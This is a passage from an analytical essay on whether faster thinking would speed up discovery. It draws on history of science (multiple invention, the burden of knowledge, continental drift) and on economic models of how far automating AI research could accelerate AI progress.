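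But scientists don't work alone. A colleague who learned different methods may notice at once what someone else has missed, and rivals have good reasons to look for mistakes. Blocking ideas do the most damage when everyone shares them, as people with the same training often do.

Copies of one AI model could be unusually prone to this problem. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) examines puzzles with several correct solutions and finds that the order in which a language model searches affects which solution it gives by default. If 1,000 copies search in the same order, many may stop at the same answer. Adding copies would then help less than adding the same number of independent researchers, unless the copies start from different ideas or criticise one another's work.

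## The historical record of what held discoveries back

People have had much the same brains throughout recorded history, but the rate of discovery has changed enormously. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that faster brains can't explain this change. The cause must be something that did change, such as writing, printing, better instruments or the growing stock of knowledge.

Even so, faster brains might have sped up discovery. If a farm's harvest triples over a century in which rainfall stays the same, rain didn't cause the increase, but more rain might still have produced a bigger harvest. We can't measure the effect of thinking speed from history, because there have never been societies whose members thought at different speeds.

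Roughly a quarter of a billion people were alive 2,000 years ago, compared with more than 8 billion today, and a far larger share of people now do research. Humanity has therefore gained many more brains working in parallel, but the individual brain is no faster, so history is better evidence about the effect of adding thinkers than about the effect of speeding them up.

### Inventions that several people made at once

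On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives other examples. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, and in the 1930s Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain independently invented the jet engine.

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. Ogburn and Thomas thought that once railways and electric motors existed, somebody was bound to combine them.

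The sociologist Robert Merton went further. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes his 1961 hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so only those made once need a special explanation. Other people, for example, remade many discoveries that the scientist Henry Cavendish had left unknown when he died. Merton (1963) also noted that historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had repeatedly pointed out multiple discoveries for a century and a half.

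But a list of multiples can't show how common they are. Ogburn and Thomas looked for parallel cases instead of taking a random sample of inventions, so they could have found 148 even if multiples were rare. They also matched inventions loosely. Their five claimants to the steamboat include the Marquis de Jouffroy, who ran one in France in 1783, and Robert Fulton, who started a passenger service in New York in 1807 and knew of earlier attempts. An invention has more inventors when a historian describes it more broadly. Merton's hypothesis is also hard to refute, because anyone can say that if the only person to make a discovery had kept quiet, someone else would have made it.

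Luck alone would produce many multiples. Suppose each possible discovery has an average of one independent finder per decade, at random. By the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent chance events, 37 percent of possible discoveries would have no finder in a given decade, 37 percent would have one, and 26 percent two or more. About 42 percent of the discoveries actually made would then be multiples, although more than a third of the possible ones would remain unmade. The hot-air balloon, for example, was invented many centuries after its prerequisites existed.

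By the same rough calculation, if everyone worked twice as fast, each possible discovery would have an average of two finders per decade, and the share that people found would rise from 63 to 86 percent. That is only 37 percent more discoveries, because much of the extra work would duplicate other work. The calculation leaves out the new problems that each discovery opens up, which would make speed more valuable.

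Multiples, where several people independently make the same discovery, are good evidence that discoveries have to wait for the knowledge they build on. Nobody could have built an electric railway without a motor, for example. Multiples also suggest that making one inventor slightly faster changes little when a rival is close behind. But if all inventors work faster, prerequisites such as the motor also arrive sooner.

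### The burden of knowledge

Prior knowledge helps only those who have learned it, and the amount a researcher must learn to reach the frontier of a field grows every year. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that inventors can respond by studying for longer or by specialising. Specialists then need to work in teams. For example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor, who conceived the microprocessor at Intel, didn't know how to turn their design into a working chip, so they relied on Federico Faggin, who did.

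Jones tested this idea with US patents from 1975 to 1999 and found three trends:

- The average age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, or by 35 percent.
- Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between one patent and the next. Jones interprets this as a 6 percent increase in specialisation per decade.

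The upward trend in starting age is fairly small. Someone who starts inventing at 29 and retires at 65 has 36 years of work. After 50 years of this trend, a successor would start 3.3 years later and lose about 9 percent of that time.

The evidence on age is also the least secure. Jones found birth dates on a public website for about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors weren't a random sample. He counted only people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, to be fairly sure of catching their first patents. The large generation born after the Second World War was passing through that age range at the time, which could account for part of the trend.

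In 31 of 36 fields, the average age at first patent was about 29, regardless of how much there was to learn. Average team size varied much more, from 1.41 people for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones explains this by supposing that people avoid careers that require more study for the same income, so fields with more to learn divide into narrower specialities instead of keeping people in education longer.

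Jones measured how much knowledge an invention relied on by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more of these predecessors had larger teams, and solo inventors who held them switched fields less often. Jones found that larger teams cited slightly less, so a tendency to cite more doesn't explain the link with team size. Teams could still have grown for unrelated reasons, such as cheaper travel and communication.

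A later study of Nobel laureates, *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011), found that the age at which they did their great work varied more over time than between fields. That age changed with the length of training and the share of the best work that was theoretical. The changes were especially large in physics around the time quantum mechanics emerged. *Displacing Science* (2024) suggests that a lighter burden of knowledge helped young physicists reach the frontier sooner in that period. If so, a new theory can lighten the burden by making some old knowledge unnecessary. But theorists may also do their best work young for other reasons.

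The burden of knowledge supports the 2017 post's claim that discovery depends on what else a person knows. It also gives a reason to want faster hardware, because knowledge is a burden only if learning is slow. Someone who learned ten times faster could finish 20 years of study in two. Jones assumes that one person can't simply hand over their expertise to another, but an AI company can copy a trained program with everything it has learned.

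### When a leading scientist dies

Researchers who have learned enough to contribute may still stay away from a field because of who leads it. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

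The researchers identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, using an algorithm that finds papers with similar words and keywords. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who hadn't died. Each comparison subfield started from a paper published in the same journal and year as a paper by one of the scientists who died, with about as many authors and citations. Until the deaths, both groups had developed in much the same way.

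After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The rise came mainly from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before. It was largest among papers that later received the most citations:

| Later citation rank among papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
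|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

The changes in the lower three quarters are too small to distinguish from chance. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions, but they cited more recent research and built less on the dead scientist's work.

Few of these scientists could have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judged grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. In line with this, the rise was about 13 percent after the deaths of the more highly cited half of the scientists.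 It was only about 4 percent after the deaths of the others, which could be due to chance.

This is some of the best evidence that something other than thinking speed holds back good work. An outsider who thought twice as fast would have had the same reason to stay away. The barrier was social, unlike mental set, because these outsiders apparently had the ideas and took them elsewhere.

The study is weaker evidence that such barriers slow science as a whole. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, so their extra papers in these subfields replaced work they would have done in others. Their papers also didn't generally overturn what the subfield believed. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that leading scientists may have helped their fields earlier in their careers. They also warn against applying the results, which come from the life sciences, to fields such as particle physics, where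 researchers depend on shared equipment.

### Age and the acceptance of new theories

Scientists who died relatively young account for most of the effect in the study by Azoulay and colleagues, whereas Planck's remark suggests that old scientists are the obstacle. Other evidence also suggests that age matters less than Planck thought. In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond published a study of how British scientists responded to Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* in the ten years after it appeared. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, reports that the study followed the written opinions of 78 scientists. Those who rejected evolution were about ten years older on average, but age explained only a small part of the differences in opinion. The journal's statement that age had no influence is therefore a little too strong.

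However, *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* describes a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, more readily than younger ones. This may be because the older geologists had more secure jobs. Someone with a permanent post risks less by supporting an idea that most colleagues reject.

Younger scientists seem quicker to use new ideas. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* analysed the text of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 and found that younger researchers more often built on recent ideas. The teams most likely to try new ideas had a young first author and an experienced last author, who is usually the head of the laboratory. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* found that small teams of early-career researchers tend to be the first to work in a new field.

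These findings are compatible, because agreeing with a theory takes much less commitment than building a career on it. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the rise of deep learning, argues that resistance often comes from the position and influence of established researchers more than from their age. If so, faster generational turnover would help only where it also weakened the control of those in charge.

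### Why continental drift took half a century

The history of plate tectonics also shows how hard it is to separate resistance from missing evidence. In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and rock formations continue from one to the other. Both continents have fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum across an ocean. Other geologists explained such fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener replied that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a land bridge couldn't have sunk into it.

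Wegener's critics had good objections. He suggested that the tides and the Earth's rotation moved the continents, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also thought Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the true figure is a few centimetres. A sensible geologist in 1925 could accept that the fossils were puzzling and still reject continental drift.

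But some of the criticism was poor. One American geologist complained that accepting Wegener's theory would mean forgetting the past 70 years of geology and starting again, which doesn't show that the theory was wrong. By the end of the 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested a better mechanism, in which heat makes the rock beneath the continents circulate slowly and carry them along. This was close to the modern view, but few geologists took it up. Geologists in South Africa were more sympathetic to Wegener's theory, probably because they worked with some of the best evidence.

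Most of the decisive evidence for continental drift came from the ocean floor after the Second World War. The US Navy paid for much of the surveying because it wanted to know more about the waters where submarines operated. In the early 1950s, Marie Tharp, who was mapping the Atlantic, noticed a deep valley along the top of its central ridge, as if the sea floor was splitting there. Her colleague Bruce Heezen at first dismissed this because it looked too much like continental drift. In 1962, Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at such ridges and moves outwards.

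Magnetic measurements could test whether new seafloor spreads from ridges. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and lava records its direction as it cools, so spreading should leave matching magnetic stripes on either side of a ridge. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews published this explanation of the stripes in 1963. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had reached it independently, but two journals had turned down his paper. By 1966, ships had recorded a strikingly symmetrical pattern in the South Pacific, and geologists had dated enough lava on land to know when the field had reversed. Most geologists changed their minds within a few years.

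More than 50 years passed between Wegener's proposal and this evidence, and prejudice can explain only part of the delay. Opinion changed quickly after the new measurements, when it should have changed slowly if prejudice had been the main cause. Geologists with faster brains might have thought of Holmes's mechanism sooner and realised earlier that they should look at the sea floor, but they would still have needed ships, instruments and dated lava. Prejudice may also have delayed the search for evidence, although a navy interested in submarines would probably not have surveyed the oceans much sooner if geologists had believed Wegener.

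### Crowded fields

In 1963, Vine and Matthews could publish a short paper that most people in their field would soon know about. Research today is far more crowded. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist, notes that most disciplines now publish about 16 times as many papers as they did 50 years ago, a doubling roughly every 12 and a half years.

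In 2021, Johan Chu and James Evans argued in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that growth in the number of papers a field publishes can hold back new ideas. They analysed 90 million papers and found that when a field publishes more papers a year, a new paper is less likely to become one of the field's most cited. Citations increasingly go to already famous papers, so the field's leading works change more slowly. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know. New ideas also arrive so quickly that few get enough attention to spread before others replace them.

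The main objection concerns what citations measure. Researchers may cite a famous paper out of habit or to reassure reviewers, even if their own thinking has moved on. Chu and Evans also used a version of the disruption index, a score meant to show whether a paper replaces earlier work. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only its references. The index is

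(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

If six later papers cite only the new one, two cite both and two cite only the references, the score is 0.4. But if a database has failed to record a paper's references, the last two counts are zero, and the paper scores the maximum of 1 as soon as another paper cites it. These gaps are more common for older papers, which could make science appear to have become less disruptive. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the decline against this objection, while *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the index altogether.

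Even if the citation patterns are real, the size of a field may not cause them. Large fields are often old, with the most important discoveries already made and few new papers that deserve to displace them. Chu and Evans compared the same fields at different sizes, but fields age as they grow, so this doesn't fully separate the effect of size from the effect of age.

If crowding does slow science, faster hardware could make the problem worse if it is only used to write papers faster. It could also help, because machines that read and criticise papers faster might find the good new ones that people miss.

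### Static memes and long stagnation

All these obstacles slowed discovery within modern science. Deutsch uses static memes, which suppress criticism, to explain the much longer standstill of early humans. On his account, faster brains would have helped these people very little, because they would have used the extra speed to copy their parents more faithfully.

The modern evidence barely tests this. The outsiders in the study by Azoulay and colleagues kept their ability to criticise and used it elsewhere until the leading scientist died. Many of Darwin's opponents changed their minds within ten years. Geologists rejected Wegener's theory for decades, but they argued about it in public and accepted continental drift when better evidence arrived. Deutsch would say that these people belonged to a culture with a tradition of criticism, so their behaviour can't show what happens in a culture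 without one.

Another, simpler explanation of the long stagnation is that early humans lived in small, scattered groups without writing, so there were few people to think of improvements, and a skill could disappear when the last person who knew it died. Progress would be very slow under these conditions even if everyone was free to criticise. Both explanations can be true, and the archaeological record of slow change fits either.

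Deutsch's account has difficulty explaining the origin of farming. People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas began to farm independently within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, after hundreds of thousands of years without farming. If static memes were the main obstacle, their weakening in so many separate cultures at around the same time would be a strange coincidence. A warmer and more stable climate is a more natural explanation. Deutsch could answer that the climate only made farming worthwhile, and that static memes still explain why most farming societies then changed so little for thousands of years. To test that, archaeologists would need to measure how strictly ancient societies suppressed criticism without inferring it from how little they invented, which would be hard to do from tools and bones.

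## Computing power and the rate of progress in statistics and forecasting models

Brains have run at the same speed throughout recorded history, but computers have become vastly faster within a single lifetime, which lets economists compare results at different speeds. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records from five fields that depend on computers and checked how results changed as the machines improved. The table shows the gain associated with each tenfold increase in computing power and the share of the variation in results that computing power statistically explains.

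| Field | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | temperature errors 0.30 to 0.36 °F smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

Two of these results are weaker than they look because they rest on little data. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein structure and found only five with usable figures for computing power. They also meant to study four oil companies, but dropped three because the data were too sparse or looked wrong.

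The percentages probably overstate the contribution of computing power. Any two things that grow steadily over the same decades will be closely correlated, and algorithms were improving at the same time as chips. A regression on computing power alone counts both improvements as the effect of faster chips. In chess, it leaves only 12 percent for everything else, although better software now lets a 486 play at about Kasparov's level. Thompson and colleagues accept that their figures implicitly include the new algorithms needed to use bigger machines.

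The gain per tenfold increase is easier to believe. The team that built Deep Blue expected about 200 rating points from a tenfold speed-up, and Blass's figure of 70 points per doubling is equivalent to about 233 per tenfold increase. Weather forecasters can test whether a computer twice as fast would help by running their present one for two hours instead of one and seeing whether the forecast improves. They do this before they ask for money for a faster computer, so we have good reason to think that the computing power causes the improvement.

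### Steady gains from exponential growth

The average error in the US weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Over those 45 years, the agency's computing power grew by roughly 50% a year, or about eight tenfold increases in total. If each tenfold increase cut the error by a third of a degree, growth in computing power would account for about 2.6 of the 2.8 degrees of improvement.

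This apparently steady progress required exponential growth in computing power. If going from 1 computer to 10 removes a third of a degree of error, removing the next third of a degree takes another 90 computers, and the one after that takes another 900. Part of the reason is that a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in all three dimensions means eight times as many boxes. The computation needed by chess programs grows in a similar way when they look further ahead.

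Part of the pattern comes from how progress is measured, though. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a lead of 242 points corresponds to odds of about four to one. So one could also say that ten times the computing power quadruples a program's odds, which sounds like a much larger gain.

Oil companies drill the easy sites first, and Thompson and colleagues estimate that BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year if its computers had not improved. BP's computing power grew by about 70 percent a year, which offset roughly 10 of those points. These numbers can't be exactly right, because without better computers a success rate of 70 percent would have reached zero in five years. But they show how faster machines could be essential to a field whose results barely improve. This may answer Hanson's point in 1998 that computers had become vastly faster without much increase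 in the rate of progress.

This evidence goes against the strong reading of "no direct connection", unless better forecasts, like good chess moves, don't count as knowledge. However, Thompson and colleagues measured performance rather than new ideas, and they picked fields that rely heavily on computers.

### Supercomputers and new ideas

Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, came closer to measuring ideas. They examined more than five million papers published between 2000 and 2024 and counted a paper as novel if it introduced a term that later papers reused. They identified supercomputer users by searching the acknowledgements, where scientists usually thank whoever gave them access.

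After adjustment for factors such as authors' institutions and earlier citations, the estimated chance of a novel term was about 5 percent for papers that used neither AI nor a supercomputer, 7 to 8 percent for papers that used one of them, and 16 percent for papers that used both. If the two effects simply added up, the last figure would be about 10 percent. Papers that used both were also more likely to be among the most cited 1 percent, and in biochemistry and genetics 5 percent of them were.

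Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that this can't establish causality, because the ablest researchers and the richest institutions may adopt new tools first. Adjusting for past citations removes some of this difference, but a scientist with an unusually promising idea may have no more past citations than a colleague without one. The people who allocate supercomputer time try to pick promising ideas, and if they choose well, the resulting papers will be more novel even if the computer contributed nothing. New terms are also an imprecise measure of new ideas, since scientists sometimes rename old ones. A lottery for computer time among equally good proposals would be a much better test.

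### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper measured research productivity by dividing a field's rate of progress by the number of people working on it, and found that it had fallen in almost every case it examined. The main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

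Research productivity in the chip industry fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level while the researchers' own computers became far faster. That would be unlikely if computing power determined the pace of research.

But we would need to know what would have happened with the computers of 1971. If faster machines made each chip researcher five times as productive, the problems must have become 90 times harder, and without the machines the industry would have needed 90 times as many people. If the machines made no difference, the problems became only 18 times harder. The data fit both possibilities equally well. The first is more plausible, because nobody could arrange billions of transistors by hand, and the software that chip designers use to do it needs fast chips.

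Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Bloom's team estimated the number of researchers from the money that companies spent on research, which pays for equipment as well as people. Some of the 18-fold increase may therefore reflect better machines rather than more researchers.

What the fall in productivity does show is that faster computers weren't enough to keep research equally easy. That supports the weak reading.

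### The bitter lesson

Many AI researchers drew a stronger conclusion about computing power. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then others did much better by using a general method, such as search or learning, with far more computation.

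Sutton's essay is some evidence against the 2017 post, because it describes methods built on human knowledge losing to general methods that used faster machines. But it also fits the claim that some ideas block others. Sutton says experts held on to methods that resembled their own thinking and resisted the ones that worked. People also had to invent the general methods before faster machines could run them.

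Researchers usually measure how much such inventions contribute to AI's progress by how much less computation a new method needs to train a model to the same level. By that measure, language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The study considered whether some methods help more on larger computers and judged the effect negligible. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute most gains of this kind to many small improvements that add up.

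In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without the best-known innovations. Together, these innovations made training less than 10 times more efficient. Adding estimates for innovations they couldn't test brought the total to less than 100 times, far below 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress in two changes whose benefit grows with scale. The larger was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reports that the transformer's measured advantage was 6.3-fold for models trained with 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this trend to the computing power available in 2023 and get 352-fold.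 The second change, a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text, adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,400-fold. Measured by logarithms, since the gains multiply, the two changes account for 88 percent of the total.

If this is right, much of the apparent progress in ideas came from running two ideas on ever larger computers. It also means that a good idea can go unnoticed when it is tested on a small computer. A researcher who tried a transformer on a weak machine might have seen a modest improvement and moved on. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

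But they trained the older networks with fewer than 10^17 operations and drew conclusions about models trained with 100,000 times as many, which is a very long extrapolation. They also didn't test the effect of better training data, which Ho suspects caused most of the progress. He points out that models improved over the past year although training computation hardly grew, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

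With the transformer, it is also hard to say whether progress came from the hardware or the idea. An LSTM on a 2023 computer would have been hundreds of times less efficient than a transformer, and a transformer on a 2012 computer would have been only somewhat better than existing models. As with the well-informed solver in the search example, the better idea and the faster hardware each made the other more valuable.

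### What r measures

Forecasters want to know what happens if AI systems take over AI research completely. Most of their models start from an equation that economists developed for research in general. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is the amount of research labour, and software improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, better software also increases research labour, because the same computers can run more or better AI researchers. If *E* grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress then accelerates if the return to research effort, *r* = λ/β, is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

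*r* is roughly the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over four decades while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so *r* was nearly 5. Research productivity collapsed in the same period, but productivity falls whenever a field needs more people to keep up the same pace, and *r* can still be well above 1. The improvement in chips didn't start an explosion, because chips couldn't do the research themselves.

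For AI, Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). They calculate that if those values held and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. After full automation, each further doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, so nine doublings would take 17 months.

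The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who acknowledge that the data are poor. They measured research effort by counting published papers, although advances in language models often borrow from work on images. The three ranges are wide. The lowest starts at 0.38, and only the range for language models, from about 1.1 to 3.2, lies entirely above 1.

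Chan and colleagues add that *r* may be too high because computing power grew quickly in the same years. If some software gains depended on bigger machines, as Gundlach and colleagues think, then estimates from historical data include progress that researchers couldn't have made with a fixed stock of computers. But *r* could also be too low, for example because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run.

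The 17-month estimate also uses an unusually high λ. It averages 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. Most economists assume it would less than double the pace, since people who work in parallel often duplicate one another's efforts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. The difference is small, but it shows that the date depends on λ as well as *r*.

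These models mostly count researchers and largely leave out how fast each one thinks. That matters because extra researchers can't speed up steps that must happen one after another. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard equation leaves out this limit, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If a company could suddenly do 100 times as much thinking but had the same computers, its progress would depend on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits progress, while above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

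Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for this. Let thinking and computing power each have a share of one half, and let thinking become *k* times as plentiful while computing power stays as it was. Research output then rises by a factor of

(½ + ½ × *k*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. Take *k* = 100. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so output rises by 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98-fold. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and output rises by (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or 30.25-fold. At exactly 1 the formula becomes the square root of *k*, which is 10.

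| Elasticity | 100 times the thinking | A million times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 30.25 | about 250,000 | no limit |

The top row is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking. The second row matches the assumption in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum post which finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress by a factor of only about 30. That would still fit a decade of progress into four months.

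To show how much thinking matters, Chan and colleagues imagine that today's AI researchers were ten times fewer or slower, and say that progress would probably slow dramatically. That is likely, but it is little evidence of how much progress would speed up if researchers were more numerous or faster. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenth of the thinking would cut output to 18 percent of its present level, while ten times the thinking would raise it by only 82 percent. Similarly, the example of the person whose brain runs 1,000 times slower refutes the strong reading but doesn't show how much a faster brain would gain.

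### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over the period while researchers did not, so they reasoned that a company that could easily replace people with computers should shift its spending towards computers. The companies did, and the resulting estimate is 2.58, which would make thinking a good substitute for computing power.

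But perhaps researchers need experiments nearly as large as the models they want to improve, and those models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu replaced a company's raw computing power with the number of such experiments it could run, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would produce no extra progress.

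Neither estimate is very reliable, partly because there are only 27 data points, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no records of how much computing power went into research, so they assumed it was a third of what went into training, for every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant in the model meant to measure their effect, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The one-third ratio is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much computing power for experiments and other unreleased training as for its final training runs.

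The choice between the two models depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Optimists about fast progress say that better researchers would choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback from AI to AI research could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the post that announced it adds that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past. But the same algorithms also make the final training runs more efficient. If companies use the saving to train more powerful models, and experiments have to grow with those models, a fixed stock of computers can run no more large experiments than before.

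The results of Gundlach and colleagues somewhat weaken the optimists' case on this point, because an idea that helps only at scale is hard to recognise in a small test. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research could improve these predictions. They consider the evidence mixed, and Cunningham and colleagues call it inconclusive.

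The answer makes a large difference to the forecasts. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of what AI companies spend on research. At an elasticity of 1, a fixed stock of computers would reduce the effective *r* to a third of its value, from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63. Progress would speed up at first, as in the table, but the acceleration wouldn't sustain itself. If the elasticity is above 1, the original range applies in the long run.

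Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking how much each improvement in AI currently helps with the next. Using an index of AI ability from Epoch AI, they calculate that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate from AI engineers' reports about their own work that a one-point rise now adds about 9 percent, and they think this figure is growing. These reports are an unreliable basis for a forecast, but they suggest that the feedback is real and still too weak to sustain itself.

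### Asking the researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results of a survey that AI Impacts carried out in 2023. AI researchers were asked how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if the cost of computing had fallen only half as far. They were asked similar questions about other inputs, such as training data, funding and researchers' own effort. Overall, the respondents thought that slower hardware gains would have substantially reduced progress in AI.

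The respondents' answers agree with Sutton's essay, which many of them had probably read. But they were guessing about a hypothetical decade, and having just watched large models succeed, they may have overestimated the role of computing power. The question was also about cheaper computing, which mostly let companies run more chips in parallel, so the answers are weak evidence about what a faster mind would achieve on the same chips.

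Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers at AI companies the more useful question of how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Managers face such decisions, so their answers should be better informed. But a doubling may be too small to settle the dispute. With equal shares, doubling the thinking alone raises output by 33 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, 41 percent at 1 and 46 percent at 2, and few managers could tell these apart. The three cases differ clearly only when thinking becomes ten or a hundred times as plentiful, and no manager has run a laboratory under those conditions for long enough to report the effect.

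## Experiments that give AI systems more computation

Researchers can test an AI model with a hundred times its usual computation. Developers can leave a language model unchanged after training, so every copy starts with the same knowledge. Researchers can then vary the test-time compute, which is the computation the model uses on a problem after training. Psychologists can't do this with people, who get tired when they think for longer and can't be copied.

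The control isn't perfect, because a model also gets new information during a run, for example from error messages when its programs fail. But it gets that information by doing more work, which is one of the ways speed is supposed to help.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model can use extra computation serially, by continuing one line of reasoning, or in parallel, by making separate attempts and choosing among them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also includes mixed methods, which search among partial solutions, and warns against treating all three kinds of use as one "budget".

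If separate attempts each succeed with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*.

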